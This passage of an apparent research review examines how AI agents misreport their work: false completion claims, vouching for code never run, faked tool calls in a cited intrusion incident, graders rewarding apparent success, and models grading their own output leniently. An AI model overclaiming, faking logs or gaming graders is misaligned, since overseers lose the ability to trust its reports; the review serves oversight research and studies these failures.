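Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. This is true of the reviews that remained incomplete. But across all 600 reports an overseer would receive, the number of misleading ones fell by a third, because far fewer reviews had a gap to disclose.

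Admissions fell from 66 to 12, possibly because the main agent doesn't always know what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

OverclaimBench measured its rates on long, tedious reviews, and everyday work may produce lower ones. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also designed the tasks by trying out versions on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

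### Reports to real developers

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports from ordinary work. (A different team, whose lead author is also called Yang, ran the household tasks in the previous section.) They took one report from each of 435 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the work, and another verified the results.

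The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. "Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" because it also covers uncontradicted claims that go further than the record supports. The researchers couldn't settle every claim from the logs, so the true share could be higher. The developers had chosen to log their sessions in public projects, so they may not be typical of people who use these tools at work.

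To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Type of claim | Share of disputed claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending items when there were ten |
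| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix live on the strength of a health check of the old version |

Users are probably more likely to notice overstated success than other kinds of false claims, because they try the feature and it fails. They may never discover that an explanation was wrong if the problem it explained has gone away. The 69.3% therefore describes only the false claims that users catch, and may be too high for false claims in general.

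Most of these agents had done real work. The one that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. Another agent tried to fix a plugin that made a program hang at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the real program still hung. An accurate report would have described the test and said that the agent had not checked startup in the real program.

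Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent responses and commands. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. These times exclude the user's reading and typing but include finishing or repairing the work, which someone would have had to do even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The false claims account for only part of this difference, because broken software annoys users even when the agent describes it accurately.

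Few of the false claims seem to have led to serious harm. The disputed cases come from a larger analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, which counts inaccurate self-reports among seven kinds of misalignment between agents and developers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that most of the episodes in that analysis wasted effort and reduced trust rather than causing damage, and that most of the visible fixes came only after the user explicitly corrected the agent. Both collections depend on users objecting in the conversation, so they don't show what happened when nobody noticed a problem.

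### Checking reports automatically

The record of an agent's work already contains the evidence, so another model can check the agent's report against it. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It breaks the report into claims, compares each one with the record of the work up to that point, and returns a verdict with the supporting evidence. The researchers based its instructions on the categories of false claims in the disputed cases. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

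Two numbers describe how such a checker performs. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so a checker can't score well just by approving every claim. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

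| | FaithDetector | Same model, simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 59.7% |

The published figures imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. With the simple request, the model missed nearly 200.

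In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a button to load more entries. FaithDetector caught this error, but the simple request didn't. In a typical false alarm, FaithDetector flagged that an agent had never confirmed that a file existed. The researchers accepted the agent's installation command as evidence, because that command normally creates the file.

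These results are encouraging, but they come from claims that the researchers could settle using the record. The same team wrote the categories, labelled the claims and built the checker, so its labels may share some of the checker's errors. In practice, the checker would also face claims that no log can settle, such as how a page looks in a browser.

### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

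False claims tend to err in one direction. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agents received a written requirement and feedback on a few sample cases. The researchers then tested the finished agents on cases the coding agents hadn't seen. Most of the work was poor, and the agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100.

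The researchers also audited 61 final reports, using AI to propose labels that they then reviewed. They counted a report as unsupported only if the coding agent's own record contradicted it. Failing the final test didn't count, since the agent had never seen the result. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure.

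In four of the nine, the coding agent vouched for code whose final version it had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both sample cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 had less excuse for saying that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. Feedback one round earlier had given both sample cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

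If both kinds of report were equally likely to be false, all nine false reports would be claims of completion only about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but 21 admissions are too few to show that admissions are never false. Even if one admission in eight were false, all 21 would be true about 6% of the time.

So little of the work in this test succeeded that an agent that always admitted partial failure would nearly always have been right. *CodeActionBench* (2026) provides a better check, because its agents succeeded more than half the time. They wrote code to move and handle objects, and stated at the end of each attempt whether they had succeeded. Three setups had 75 attempts each.

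| | First setup | Second setup | Third setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that the agent called a success | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| Successful attempts that the agent called a failure | 1 of 55 | 0 of 37 | 1 of 34 |

The agents falsely claimed success 27 times and falsely claimed failure twice. So the pattern also appears where success is common.

An agent that truthfully admits one fault may leave out others, and Wang and colleagues checked only whether the record contradicted what the agent had written. False statements can also make the work look worse than it was. In one of the nine unsupported reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one had scored 36 and 22. It also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had got worse.

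The agents that the coding agents built also made false claims. Of 33 products that added features to existing software, 13 reported results at least once that their own logs or files contradicted. One reported that a change had been applied exactly once, but the log showed that it had never been applied. An overseer who relies on such a product would need to check its reports as well as the report of the agent that built it.

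### Why agents overclaim

One explanation for inaccurate reports is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, a grader often gives a single score to a whole attempt. If the grader sees only the final report, or is persuaded by a confident one, a false claim of completion scores as high as real completion. An honest admission of failure may even score lower, which would train the model to leave it out.

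There is some direct evidence that graders can reward models for appearing to succeed. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blames its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to simulate the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from the judging model without making the simulation more accurate.

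Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training may never have distinguished between doing the work and then reporting it done, and just reporting it done. If every training task is short enough that the model always does the work it reports, both behaviors earn the same reward. A model that learned only to report that the work is done would look honest until it met a task long enough for skipping work to save effort. This could happen even if the grader never accepted a false report.

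The two explanations suggest different remedies. If graders are rewarding persuasive reports, they need to compare each report with the record. If training never separated the two rules, better graders won't help until training also includes tasks where models tend to stop early.

OpenAI has tried giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which it released after introducing this training, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training may have helped somewhat, but there is no version without it to compare them with. It may also matter that an impossible task usually produces an error that the agent has to explain, whereas skipping a file in a tedious task produces no error.

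A third explanation is that the agent was simply mistaken, and this fits many of the false claims about whether work succeeded. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository seems to have believed it had finished. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that mistook working code for a completed business task. One scheduled staff leave without following a rule that days off must be consecutive, then reported success.

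Most of the honest mistakes that survive into agents' final reports will probably be overclaims, even if the agents have no tendency to exaggerate. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will usually keep working and may discover its mistake, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded stops and writes its report. Similarly, an agent that forgets it has read a file can read it again, but one that wrongly remembers reading it moves on.

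This explanation is much less convincing for an agent that opens one proof out of 240 and claims to have read them all. It also fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' finding that agents could answer nearly all questions about the state of their work. However, Xu and colleagues used different tasks, and an agent that can look something up doesn't necessarily do so before writing a report.

In some cases, an agent's final report may not reflect any judgement about its work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that models controlling simulated bodies sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misread the situation or reported success as a default way to end the task, and it isn't possible to tell which from their behaviour alone.

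No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training pressure causes overclaiming. In real coding sessions, agents that overstated their success had usually done something useful but misjudged its effect, so plain error probably accounts for much of that overstatement. False claims about the agent's own actions are harder to explain without some influence from training.

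The cause of an inaccurate report also affects how far an overseer can trust the agent's logs. An agent that makes honest mistakes has no reason to tamper with them, but one that has learned to satisfy a grader might do so if it expects the grader to read them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Checking a report against the logs is reliable only if the agent can't write to them.

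### What developers measure

Developers have begun to include measures of agents' false reports in their system cards, the safety and capability documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags cover more than false reports, so the lower count doesn't establish that Astra's reports are more accurate.

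Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. This agrees with the previous section's results on long software projects, where Fable 5.1 admitted problems more often than most models. But Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A model can therefore become more accurate about its own work without becoming more honest in general, and an overseer's instructions may affect how accurate its reports are.

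## Do models grade their own work more leniently?

Models grade their own work more leniently when they have just produced it in the same conversation. Most of that leniency disappears when the same model judges the work in a new session. Telling the model who wrote the work has little effect. A new session can't help with mistakes the model doesn't recognize, though a different model sometimes catches them.

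High marks for a model's own work don't prove leniency, because the work may deserve them, as GPT's patches may have in Kaddour and colleagues' comparison. In a fair test, the same judge marks the same work twice, once when it is presented as the judge's own and once when it is presented as someone else's.

### One patch, two conversations

Khullar and colleagues made this comparison with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They call the difference in marks *self-attribution bias*. For the baseline, they put the work in the user's message in a new conversation, without naming an author. In the other versions, the work appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, which implied that the model had produced it without stating so.

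| Setting | What the models rated, mostly from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Code correctness | Their own patches for software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve |
| Code risk | Their own patches, after comments planted in the code had led them to write something insecure |
| Email | Their own handling of company email, which could include leaking confidential documents |
| Computer use | 200 fixed scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails |
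| Essays and quizzes | Mostly fixed texts about moral dilemmas, and multiple-choice answers |

Models rated their patches as more correct and less risky when the patches appeared as their own. The shift was larger for failing patches than for passing ones, so the ratings distinguished the two less well. GPT-5's AUROC on its own patches was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the request for a rating came in a later message, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response that contained it.

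The drop in AUROC is more believable than the starting level. Other studies found AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.83 for reviews of finished patches, and Khullar and colleagues don't explain why their starting AUROC is so much higher. A reader of their online summary also noticed that most judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and asked whether the ratings carried much information.

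The safety results include some much larger changes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

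In the computer-use tests, some models denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The researchers left those cases out, so the results cover only cases where the model accepted the harmful action as its own.

### Why fresh work gets the most lenient marks

Khullar and colleagues also replaced the judge's own patches with other models' patches. Ratings then rose much less, and often not at all. This rules out the possibility that asking a follow-up question raises marks for any patch, because ratings of other models' patches would have risen as much. Ignorance can't explain the judge's higher marks for its own patch either, since the same model had given the same patch a lower mark in a new conversation.

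The researchers suggest that a model somehow recognizes its own answer, and that having produced the answer commits the model to it. Their experiment can't separate these two effects. A patch by another model may look out of place in the judge's part of the conversation, so the judge may not treat it as its own. Another reader of the summary asked how much of the effect came from the steps that led up to the work, and how much from having the work in the conversation twice.

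The bias was inconsistent when the judges hadn't written the essays. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded 0.74 points more leniently when an essay was presented as its own, but Gemma 3 27B graded 2.42 points more harshly, and seven of the ten models were harsher overall. A developer who tests a model's self-grading on a fixed set of examples could therefore find no bias and still get lenient grades once the model judges its own live work.

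### Style, commitment and blind spots

A model may favour its own work because it gives higher scores to that style, because it stays consistent with its earlier output, or because it can't detect its own mistakes. These causes are easy to confuse, but a different comparison tests each one.

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Preference for a familiar style | A judge in a new session sees its own bad answer and another model's equally bad answer |
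| Commitment to an earlier answer | The same answer appears as the model's own, appears as the user's, or stays hidden |
| Shared blind spots | A different model judges the same work |

Much of the interest in the first cause comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who tested models on news summaries in 2024. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models could recognize their own text and preferred it, and that models that were better at recognizing it had a stronger preference for it. Researchers call a model's preference for its own text *self-preference*.

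But a judge may choose its own bad answer simply because the question is hard and it can't tell good answers from bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took cases in which a judge had compared its own answer with a better one from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer to the same question, also worse than the better one, and measured the difference:

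$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's worse answer})$$

The table gives some of their results. The third column follows from the other two figures.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
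| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, news summaries | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, although about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured other models' worse summaries more than their own. That reversal depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summary was better. Larger Qwen models still clearly preferred their own answers, even on questions with a definite solution.

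The 10.4% is little reassurance for an overseer, because a judge that votes for a wrong answer 40% of the time, regardless of its source, still approves a lot of bad work.

Where self-preference remains, familiar wording may not explain it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that marked answers against lists of criteria. It compared outputs that were about equally predictable to each judge, a common measure of familiarity, and reported the bias as a ratio, where 1 means equal treatment. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming, but only 1.03 for health questions. It reached 1.88 for programming outputs that the judge identified as its own.

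### Sticking to an answer, or dropping it too easily

According to Song's *Cross-Context Review*, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, saw the same problem in two of the three models they asked to "think again carefully". GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 became less accurate because they abandoned too many correct answers, while GPT-4o kept most of its answers and didn't get worse. All three were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a model's decision to change an answer was some evidence that the answer was wrong.

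The same model can be committed to its own answers and still change a correct one on request. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to give a final answer. They either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice from an imaginary second model.

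Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When it received no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden but 21 points too high when the answer was visible. But when the first answer was hidden and the imaginary model disagreed with it, Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated reliability justified. A prompt such as "are you sure?" may therefore measure how easily a model backs down as much as how well it judges its answer.

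The researchers also checked whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time when shown the wrong number, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer. Gemma therefore does reconsider the question, at least when the error is obvious.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

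$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text but only 20% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 0.75, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. Some of this drop may be due to position rather than authorship, because the model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's text but continues an existing reply when the error is in its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects.

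### Mistakes that look right from anywhere

Most of the errors Tsui tested were planted, so the models had no particular tendency to make them. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so commitment accounts for at least that share of the uncorrected errors. The models missed the rest both in their own output and in a user's message, probably in large part because they lacked the knowledge to spot them.

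If so, a judge with different knowledge should do better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Each judge saw only a problem and an answer, so it had no earlier conversation to stay consistent with. The answers came from the judge itself, from related models, or from other model families.

They measured how much a judge helps when it can keep rejecting answers until it finds one it accepts:

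$$\text{gain} = P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{judge accepts it}) - P(\text{answer is correct})$$

A judge's gain is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If 60% of all answers are correct but 75% of accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Even when judging other families, models accepted more wrong answers from those whose solutions resembled their own.

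These results are consistent with models in the same family sharing blind spots, but the comparison is biased in favour of checking across families. A strong model's own mistakes tend to be on hard questions, whereas its average for other families includes weaker models with more obvious mistakes and more room for improvement. A judge may also prefer solutions similar to its own because of their style, though Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that style explains only a small part of the effect.

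### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models often correct themselves as they write. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, and attributed this to training data. The typical example in one large collection of reasoning examples contained 30 words or phrases that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", and the typical example in another contained 170. In ordinary training collections, the typical example contained none.

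Reasoning doesn't reliably make models fairer when they grade finished work. When Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason more about the risk of its code, its self-attribution bias didn't consistently shrink. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, rated their own answers higher than neutral judges did and were not clearly less biased than an ordinary model. That comparison lacked the control for hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues included it and found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step before voting reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

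Lu and colleagues suggest that, like the agents that test their own code, a model that has already fixed the errors it can find gains little from another check. This would explain both sets of results. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. In the two Qwen families they studied, training for reasoning made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging other families' answers.

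### When is checking easier than producing?

A model can judge a solution without being able to solve the problem. Filling in a sudoku may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Lu and colleagues found that checking brought larger gains on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about facts. Checking who won a prize takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

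Even on the easier kinds of task, models gained little from checking their own answers. Song cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no cases where models successfully corrected themselves using only feedback they were prompted to give on their own answers, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

A judge has more evidence if it can run an independent test or compare the work with a reference, as FaithDetector did when it checked reports against the record. The judges in Khullar and colleagues' study rated patches without test results, so we don't know how much of the bias would remain if they saw a patch fail a test.

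### Changing the name, the session or the model

Changing the stated author of a piece of work has little effect on a model's rating of it. When Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a new conversation, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, another model, or nobody. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models rated each other's plans for defending computer networks with the names swapped, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, for example. Across 108 comparisons, a judge's rating changed by an average of zero when the plan carried the judge's own name.

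Moving the work to a new session removes the more important cue. Khullar and colleagues found that models in the baseline conversations had almost no tendency to rate their own patches above other models' patches.

It is less clear that a new session helps a reviewer find specific errors. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the model review them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* later added models from other developers as reviewers. The table gives the reviewers' F1 scores.

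| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Opus, same session | 27.1% |
| Opus, second review in the same session | 21.7% |
| Opus, new session | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, new session | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new session | 27.0% |

Only Opus's second review in the same session differed significantly from its review in a new session. The test may understate the benefit of a new session because the errors were inserted after Opus had finished writing, so it had no earlier commitment to them. The records are also weak. Song excluded one set of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and couldn't verify the other Opus reviews.

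Changing the model affected which errors the reviewer found more than starting a new session did. Two Opus reviews from new sessions shared 52% of their findings, and a same-session and a new-session review shared 60%. Opus and GPT-5.4 shared only 46%. Together, one review from each model found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Opus reviews found 64. Part of that gain probably comes from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

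The better reviewer also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% on tutorials, compared with 24.5% for Opus, but on code it scored 29.8%, compared with 40.7% for Opus. The GPT and Gemini reviewers also lacked some knowledge about Claude. A keyword search of their false alarms found 136 in which they said that features or tools specific to Claude did not exist.

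## Do models know things about their own work that an outsider cannot see?

Models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but researchers have found it mainly in narrow tests, such as predicting the second letter of an answer. There is little evidence that this knowledge includes whether a model's own finished work is correct. A model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. But a different model's activations often predict those errors nearly as well.

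The answer affects which model an overseer should ask. The model that did the work is worth asking if it has access to information about that work that no reviewer could supply. Otherwise, a separate reviewer with the same transcript could judge the work just as well, without the leniency that models show towards work they have just produced.

### Access or inference?

A model can be right about itself without having any information that an outsider lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The researchers therefore count a process as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably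 than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

Song, Lederman and colleagues applied this standard to a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. In an earlier study, a model had written a sentence about elephants and correctly judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. They repeated the test with two GPT and two Gemini models, sometimes asking for a "factual" sentence and sometimes for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's, and no better than chance. The test is hard to pass because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its token probabilities, so the model may have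 no internal information about the setting.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed what has become the standard test:

1. Choose a kind of fact about model A that researchers can check by running it.
2. Train A on many examples of such facts about itself.
3. Train a different model, B, on the same examples about A.
4. Ask both models about A's behaviour on new questions.
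5. Swap the roles, so that neither model can win just by being more capable.

If each model predicts itself better than the other can, it seems to be using information that wasn't in the examples. Some studies skip the training and only show both models the same prompt or transcript.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's output would be if it were told to continue a certain sentence, whether its next number in a sequence would be even, and whether it would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained them on 30,000 examples and then tested them on new sets of questions.

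| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Training produced most of this ability, since GPT-4o had predicted its own behavior correctly only 32.6% of the time before training. More examples did not help the outsider catch up, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point when predicting itself.

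The researchers suggest that a model does this by *self-simulation*, in which it works out internally what it would write, then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models could not predict properties of their own long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer under pressure. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

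Self-simulation helps little in overseeing finished work, because once a model has given its answer, anyone can read the answer's second character. Simulating an answer also shows only what the model would say, not whether it would be right.

### Explaining one's own decisions

A finished answer does leave open why the model gave it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations of their decisions help others predict what they will do next. In one task, a model read a patient's details, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained the decision. A second model then predicted the first one's decision about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

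$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 points that were left to gain, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

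To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by a statistically clear margin, but substitute explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Four of the five families reason before answering, and a model can use that reasoning when it explains itself. Gemma, which doesn't reason first, had the smallest lead. An overseer who can read the reasoning has the same advantage as the model.

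This was also an easier test than the standard one, because the other models had not been trained on the decisions of the model they were standing in for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the full test on a similar question. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it only once in 30 attempts.

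They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, from the same number about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four trained versions matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the transcript.

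This result bears more directly on oversight than the second-character test, because the model answered questions about work it had just done, with the transcript in its context. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Li and colleagues found privileged access using the same two models and the narrower question of whether an answer would change if the researchers removed a planted hint. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before training can bring out any private knowledge, which would take more examples when the behaviour is more varied.

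### Special access or just similarity?

A model may predict its own behavior well only because nothing else is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection to Binder and colleagues' results. Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data, design and size, so each might be bad at predicting the other even if neither can introspect. (Siyuan Song also led the study on temperature; a different Song tested reviews in new sessions.)

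They tested 21 open models without any extra training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure came from asking the models questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match another model's, even when the two models are nearly identical. The 21 models included some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

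On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed most, a model's answers matched its own probabilities only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.25, and matched those of very similar models about as well. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, they found no extra agreement between a model's answers and its own probabilities. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word, gave the same result. A model's answers therefore contained some information about its probabilities, but no more than a similar model's answers did.

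Binder and colleagues have some evidence that their models had learned more than fixed facts about themselves. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its predictions must therefore depend partly on how it currently works. But a nearly identical model that had gone through the same training might also have predicted the new behaviour, and neither study trained such models to predict each other.

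The dispute matters less to an overseer than to a philosopher. A fresh session runs the same model as the original, so it has any advantage that comes from similarity. An overseer would have a reason to prefer the original session's judgement only if that session had access to something in it that the fresh one lacks.

### Asking a model about its habits

People often ask a model how it tends to behave, rather than how it did on one task. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' answers to such questions describe AI models in general. The study measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, including how often they gave up correct answers under pressure, cheated on tasks, or lied. Three of the models were tested both with and without reasoning. Each model also estimated its own rates in different situations. The table gives the average correlation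 between these estimates and real behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the estimates don't track behaviour.

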